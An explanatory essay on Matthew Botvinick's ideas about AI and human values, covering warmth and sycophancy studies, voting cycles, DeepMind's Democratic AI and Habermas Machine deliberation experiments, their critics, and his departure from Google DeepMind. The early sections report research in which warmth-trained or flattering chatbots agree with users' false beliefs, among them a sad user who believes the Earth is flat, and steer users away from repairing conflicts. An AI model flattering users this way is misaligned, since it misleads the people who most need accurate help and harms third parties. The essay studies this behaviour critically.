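These results support Botvinick's view that ability is not enough, but they come from a game in which the partners could not speak, so a partner could seem warm only by behaving well. The partners that people found warm did leave more of the other player's coins alone. The follow-up also found that people judged warmth partly by how the partner treated them. In its final experiment, 1,040 people exchanged tokens with an AI partner, and differences in how closely the partner's incentives matched theirs explained about 9% of the variation in first-round warmth ratings and about 31% after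 two rounds.

### When warmth is only a manner

A language model can sound caring whether or not its advice is good. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether sounding warmer changes the advice. They rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer, while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. Human raters confirmed that the new versions seemed warmer.

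The new versions also made more mistakes on questions about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who was feeling down said they thought the Earth was flat, and the warm model sympathised and agreed.

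Retraining in general probably did not cause the extra errors, because when Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models to give cold, direct replies instead, these performed about as well as the originals or better. The warm models had not lost much ability either. All but the smallest did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. They seem to have learned to put agreement ahead of accuracy. The results show that training a model to seem more caring can make it worse at helping the people who most need help. But the five models date from 2024 and the training targeted only style, so the results do not show that warmth always reduces accuracy.

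Botvinick's test relies on people noticing the difference, but they often don't. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became less willing to repair the conflict. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Yet participants trusted it more than one that did not flatter them, rated its answers higher and were more likely to want to use it again. Such flattery is common. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, a study in *Science* found that chatbots were 49% more likely than a human to affirm a user's existing view.

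A flattering model could therefore pass the "ultimate Turing test" as Botvinick worded it, because the test depends on whether people *feel* deceived. His remark that warmth is a pattern of behaviour suggests a better version. Testers could check what the system does when pleasing the user conflicts with helping them, such as when a sad user is wrong about a medicine. They would also need to count the effects on other people, since someone quarrelling with the user doesn't rate the chatbot.

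### One agent and three people

People would disagree even if an AI system had exact information about what each of them wanted. Botvinick mentioned social choice theory without working through an example, but a standard one shows the difficulty. Suppose one AI agent has to choose the evening's music for three people. The options are a robot pianist (A), a human pianist (B) and a recording (C).

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
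|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Ann and Cara prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. Ann and Ben prefer B to C, so B beats C. But Ben and Cara prefer C to A, so C beats A. Whichever option the agent chooses, two of the three people would prefer the same alternative.

Holding the votes in stages produces a winner, but whoever sets the order can choose which one. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so the option held back until the second vote always wins. For example, if the agent first puts A against B, A wins and then loses to C.

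Awarding points doesn't help either. With two points for a first choice and one for a second, every option gets three points. The agent could ask how strongly each person feels, but then it would need a way to compare Ann's enthusiasm with Ben's, and they might disagree about that too. The agent already knows the three rankings perfectly, so learning more about them wouldn't help. Someone has to choose the procedure, which is why Botvinick's argument leads to politics.

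### Putting a rule to the vote

Botvinick told Fridman that his group had been trying to run experiments that would "take the first small steps" towards understanding what happens when people and AI systems interact, rather than write philosophy papers. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) reports one of these efforts. Botvinick co-authored the paper and supervised the work jointly with the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield.

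The researchers asked whether an AI could design a way of sharing money that people would vote for. In each round of their game, four players received coins and decided how many to put into a common fund. One player always received 10 coins, and the other three each received the same amount, between 2 and 10. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule then divided it among the players.

The AI's rule competed with three established ones. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally. The libertarian rule pays players in proportion to the number of coins they put in, and the liberal egalitarian rule pays them in proportion to the *share* of their own coins that they put in. Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the others put in both of their 2 coins. The fund of 11 coins grows to 17.6, and the rules divide it as follows:

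| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a drawback. Equal division rewards players who contribute nothing. The libertarian rule preserves the original inequality. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets back only 2.5, and so has little reason to contribute.

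To find a better rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. They then used reinforcement learning to find the rule that won the most votes from these simulated players, tested it on new people and used the new data to improve the simulation.

In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted in a final, paid game. A rule with three of the group's four votes had a 75% chance of being used, so players had no reason to vote tactically. The AI's rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian one and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. But at the highest level of inequality, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule.

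The winning rule mostly paid players according to the share of their coins they contributed, but gave almost nothing to anyone who put in less than about half. The researchers also gave 61 former players about an hour of training as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won, but 63.3% of a new group of 244 players preferred the AI's rule. The referees had given too little to poorer players who contributed generously.

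Another comparison shows why the data from real people mattered. The researchers trained a second AI rule on simulated players who cared only about maximising their own earnings. When players started with unequal amounts, this rule paid out mainly to the three poorer ones, who made up the majority. When real people played under it, the rich players soon stopped contributing, which left everyone worse off. The original AI rule was preferred by 57.2% of participants.

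The rich player had some protection because the others needed that player's coins, but a minority with nothing to withhold would have none from a system trained to win majorities. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this "tyranny of the majority" problem and suggest building safeguards for minorities into the training. They also reject "AI government" and present their method as a way to develop policies, with elected people still deciding whether to adopt them.

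They argue that letting people vote frees AI researchers, who may be biased or unrepresentative, from having to choose the system's goal. This is only partly true, because the researchers still chose the game, the rival rules and the principle that the majority wins. They also avoided the problem of Ann, Ben and Cara, because players compared two rules at a time and the AI's rule beat every rival overall. With a different set of rules, the majorities might have formed a cycle.

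The players voted based on their own experience of the rules and had no chance to discuss their reasons or change one another's minds. Botvinick later addressed this missing part of democracy in his work on the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a divided group might jointly endorse.

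## AI as an aid to democratic deliberation

In January 2025, Botvinick gave a talk at Harvard's Kempner Institute called *Can AI Save Democracy?*. In the abstract, he described widespread distrust of democratic institutions and a worldwide trend towards illiberal politics, and noted that digital technology had received some of the blame. He asked whether AI might instead help to reinvigorate democracy, and gave research on finding common ground as an example. In 2020 he had wondered what an AI system should do when people want different things, and he was now asking whether AI could help them agree.

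However, distrust of institutions is a different problem from disagreement between citizens. People who agree about what parliament should do may still distrust it, perhaps because it ignores them. A tool for finding common ground could help a parliament learn what people would accept, but trust would also depend on how the parliament responded.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Botvinick and eleven colleagues had published the research three months earlier in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). They named their system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who, by their summary, proposed that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. The system works like a mediator who sees each party in private and then proposes something they might all accept.

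In the experiments, groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to one another. Each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person privately wrote an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model read the opinions and drafted many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, the personalised reward model, used each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
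4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose which statements to show.
5. The participants ranked those statements themselves, and the same rule picked a winner.
6. Each person privately wrote a critique of the winner. The system used the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants ranked these too.
7. The participants chose between the winning first statement and the winning revised one.

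Both models were versions of Chinchilla, an older DeepMind language model. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly and the second on how those participants had ranked them.

The voting rule matters because a language model may draft the same idea several times. Suppose three of five people want votes at 16 with more civics lessons, and two want no change. The model drafts three near-identical versions of the first position, and each of its supporters prefers a different one. If only first choices count, each version gets one vote and "no change" wins with two. If the rule compares statements in pairs, each version beats "no change" by three to two. Tessler and colleagues therefore chose a rule whose result near-copies cannot distort. One such rule, the Schulze method, can also find a winner in many voting cycles. Ann, Ben and Cara's disagreement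 about music would still end in a tie because it is perfectly balanced.

Another advantage over a vote on the evening's music is that the system can draft a compromise nobody in the group had thought of, rather than being limited to fixed options.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, most of them recruited online. To compare the system with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. The mediators received training and a generous bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%.

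The AI's lead over motivated amateurs was modest. Professional mediators would be a harder test, and much of their work is talking to people. The human mediators also had no critique phase, so the experiment compared first drafts. The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length.

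A separate group of 155 people judged the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's position. They also thought the statements less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion, which supports the researchers' description of them as less biased. But their ratings did not differ significantly on whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

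The critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in all, people chose the revised statement over the first one 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people preferred the revisions only because they had put more work into them, the researchers asked another 245 people to write critiques, then showed them some revisions generated with the critiques and some generated without them. The groups ranked the revisions that used their critiques higher.

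The researchers measured how united a group was by taking the difference between the percentages that agreed and disagreed with a position. A group split 80 to 20 scored 60, and a unanimous group scored 100. Scores rose after people used the system but not after they exchanged opinions without a mediator. A virtual citizens' assembly, with participants chosen to represent the UK population, produced similar results. The changes were small. At a talk reported in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), Tessler said that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected.

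The first statements weighted minority and majority opinions in proportion to their numbers, so one dissenter in a group of five counted for about a fifth. The statements revised after the critiques gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight, yet participants' own opinions moved towards the majority's position. A dissenter might consider this fair, or might suspect that the extra weight given to minority views had made the majority's position easier to accept.

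### Participation, deliberation and equality

Botvinick also co-wrote a follow-up paper, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in August 2025. In a later version, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) ask whether such a system could ease a conflict the political scientist James Fishkin described between three democratic goals: having as many people as possible take part, counting everyone's voice equally, and having people think the issues through together. Existing methods usually achieve two of these at the expense of the third. A national vote includes everyone equally but involves little discussion. An online forum lets many people argue, but organised groups can dominate it. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample studies and discusses an issue with equal voices, but only a few people take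 part.

AI could help because a human mediator cannot combine the opinions of a thousand people. The paper proposes doing this in stages. A thousand residents would first sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would draft a statement for each table, combine these in groups of ten, and then combine the ten resulting statements into one. This would produce 111 statements, and residents could check at each stage whether the combined statement reflected the ones it was drawn from. If the system instead drew a single statement directly from 1,000 opinions, it would be hard to tell whether it had made some of those opinions up.

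Working in stages can let a minority control the result, as can elections with constituencies. If each stage simply followed the majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents would be enough, provided they were six of the ten people at six tables in each of six clusters (6 × 6 × 6 = 216). The Habermas Machine gives some weight to minorities, which should reduce this risk, but the experiments used groups of about five and did not test combining groups. Tessler, Evans and colleagues acknowledge that larger groups might also produce short, bland statements.

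They admit several other limits:

- The reward model may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Those people would then have less influence, even though the rule counts every predicted ranking equally. One remedy is to show participants the predictions and let them make corrections.
- The system assumes that people give their honest opinions. Someone who learned how it worked might exaggerate to pull the statement their way, and the temptation would be greater if the result affected a real policy.
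- The original design combined opinions without checking whether the facts in them were true. Citizens' assemblies often hear from experts first.

The last limit affects how to read the main results, because the experiments measured how much people liked a statement and whether their opinions converged, and a group can like and agree on a statement that is wrong. The follow-up paper suggests that an AI could supply balanced information or help people find sources, but warns that this could steer participants towards a predetermined conclusion.

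### Whose idea of democracy

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Nicolás Palomo Hernández, a researcher at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Florence, argues that the problems begin with the system's goal and that its designers misread Habermas. In his interpretation, people who deliberate must be open to agreement, but they need not reach it. They may discover that their positions are irreconcilable, which a system built to produce agreement treats as a failure. Any decision they do reach must remain open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar objection by another critic, Volpe.

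The Knight paper partly answers this objection. It argues that common ground can include a statement that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which might set the agenda for a later discussion. It also treats the AI's statements as proposals that people can reject. The method could therefore accommodate disagreement, but the researchers trained the system they tested to win endorsement. That system would describe a disagreement frankly only when it predicted that people would prefer this to a vaguer statement they could all accept. The objection applies to this training goal, which the researchers could change.

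Palomo Hernández also objects that a language model wrote the questions from the designers' examples, and that the designers then removed questions they thought might provoke offensive comments. The examples included a question about whether horoscopes are good for people but, he notes, none about regulating large technology companies. This is a fair criticism of the experiments but not of the system itself, because, as he acknowledges, groups could use it to discuss questions of their own choosing.

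He also criticizes the system's idea of fairness as utilitarian, because the system adds up how much each person is likely to agree with each statement and picks the one with the highest total. The 2022 predecessor did this, but the 2024 system combines rankings instead.

His most serious objection is that the participants never reason with one another. They write and vote alone, and he concludes that this is not deliberation. He attributes their changes of opinion to the machine imposing a likely agreement on them rather than to argument.

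That goes too far, because participants explained their reasons, read statements based on other people's reasons and improved those statements with their critiques. But their arguments reached one another only through the AI, which they could not question. Nobody could ask another participant what she meant, or point out that she had misunderstood an objection. When an audience member raised this problem at the talk reported by The GovLab, Tessler accepted that the method was "minimally deliberative" and suggested combining it with ordinary discussion.

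The Knight paper defends privacy because people may be more candid when nobody can judge them, but it concedes that privacy also makes them miss the chance to build trust and empathy. Trust and empathy might matter little to a committee agreeing on the text of a document, but a great deal to neighbours who have to live with the decision.

H. S. Sætra raised a related worry in Communications of the ACM in December 2024. If people believe an AI's statements are neutral, they may examine them less carefully, which would make the system a "consensus machine". Participants in the experiments knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. They still wrote critiques that improved the statements, but the procedure required critiques. People using such a system in everyday life might accept the first draft.

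### Sending robots to the gym

Audrey Tang, who became Taiwan's digital minister in 2016, objects to leaving deliberation to machines even when they do it well. *Communal AI for a Plural World* (Tang, 2025) describes a trend towards having chatbots interview people individually and then deliberate among themselves. The resulting policies may be good, but Tang compares this to sending robots to the gym to lift weights for us. The robots can lift a great deal, while our "civic muscle" wastes away. Tang thinks the main purpose of deliberation is the relationships and skills that people build by doing it, and that better policies are almost a by-product.

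On another occasion, Tang named the Habermas Machine as an example and described it as software that builds a "digital twin" of each person and lets the twins deliberate in a simulation. This does not match the published system, in which real people write the opinions and critiques and rank the statements. The closest thing to a digital twin is the reward model, but it only predicts rankings and does not argue on anyone's behalf.

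Tang's description fits a later project much better. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Michiel Bakker, one of the two lead researchers on the Habermas Machine, is a co-author, which may add to the confusion between the two systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* explains how they differ. In mediated deliberation, the Habermas Machine's approach, real people take part throughout, so it can include only those who turn up. In Habermolt, an agent learns a person's views, represents them in their absence and then returns to them for correction.

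The gym comparison is still a partly valid criticism of the Habermas Machine, because participants have to state and defend a view but never have to listen to someone who disagrees and answer on the spot. In the talk *Civic Wave* (2026), Tang added that people go to the gym partly to make friends, which is close to the Knight paper's concession about trust and empathy. Participants in the experiments often reported learning about other viewpoints. A better test of Tang's claim would check, some weeks later, whether they or people who had deliberated face to face could better explain an opponent's case without help.

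Tang's own example also uses AI. In March 2024, Taiwan's government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do about deepfake fraud, in which scammers imitate real people. It chose 447 of the volunteers to match the population on characteristics such as occupation, gender and location. They talked online in groups of about ten for roughly an hour. Language models then combined the ideas from the 45 groups, much as the Habermas Machine combines people's views, except that these participants had already talked to one another. More than 85% of them supported the resulting proposals, and parliament passed two laws within months.

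Tang also credits more than 100 such collaborative meetings with raising trust in Taiwan's presidency from 9% in 2014 to over 70% by 2020. If Tang is right, deliberation would help reduce the distrust that Botvinick described at Harvard. But Taiwan elected a different president in 2016, and by 2020 its government had won wide praise for containing the coronavirus, so the figures do not show how much the meetings contributed.

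### Why Botvinick left Google DeepMind

One question the Knight paper leaves open is who should be responsible for training and running an AI mediator. Botvinick's departure from the company that built the Habermas Machine makes that question partly a practical one.

In April 2026, Botvinick wrote that he had left Google DeepMind because of "tangible pressure" to avoid work that might upset the US administration. His example was using "the 'd' word", meaning democracy. Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the remark in *AI #164*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. Botvinick did not say who applied the pressure, what form it took or which projects it affected. Google does not seem to have replied publicly, and Botvinick does not seem to have given a fuller account.

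He did not say when he left Google DeepMind either. The January 2026 version of the Knight paper still lists him there, while news coverage in March named him among the founding hires of the Anthropic Institute. He probably left in early 2026, or somewhat earlier if the paper's affiliations were out of date.

Botvinick gave political pressure on research as his reason for leaving. But the newsletter places his remark "this is why I left" under a Bloomberg headline about Google workers who had once led the fight against military AI and were now on the sidelines, so it could look like a protest against military work. Others did leave over Google's work for the Pentagon, though their cases don't confirm Botvinick's account. Alex Turner explains in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026) that he resigned after Google agreed to supply AI without restrictions against killer robots or mass surveillance.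 Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over current military contracts.

He was well placed to notice such pressure, as a senior director whose own research was about democracy. But he was describing a former employer while working for a competitor, and no published document or named colleague supports his account. Any pressure fell short of a complete ban, since the Knight paper has "democratic" in its title, most of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, and its January 2026 version came out a year into the administration he was describing. But its authors had already presented the work in April 2025, so it is little evidence of whether the company discouraged new projects.

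Palomo Hernández suspected that research like this served as marketing for Google by making AI look beneficial and weakening demands for regulation. If Botvinick is right, Google later saw the same subject as a political risk. Either motive would be a reason not to let one company control a system that mediates between citizens, since the company could change or withdraw the system whenever its interests changed.
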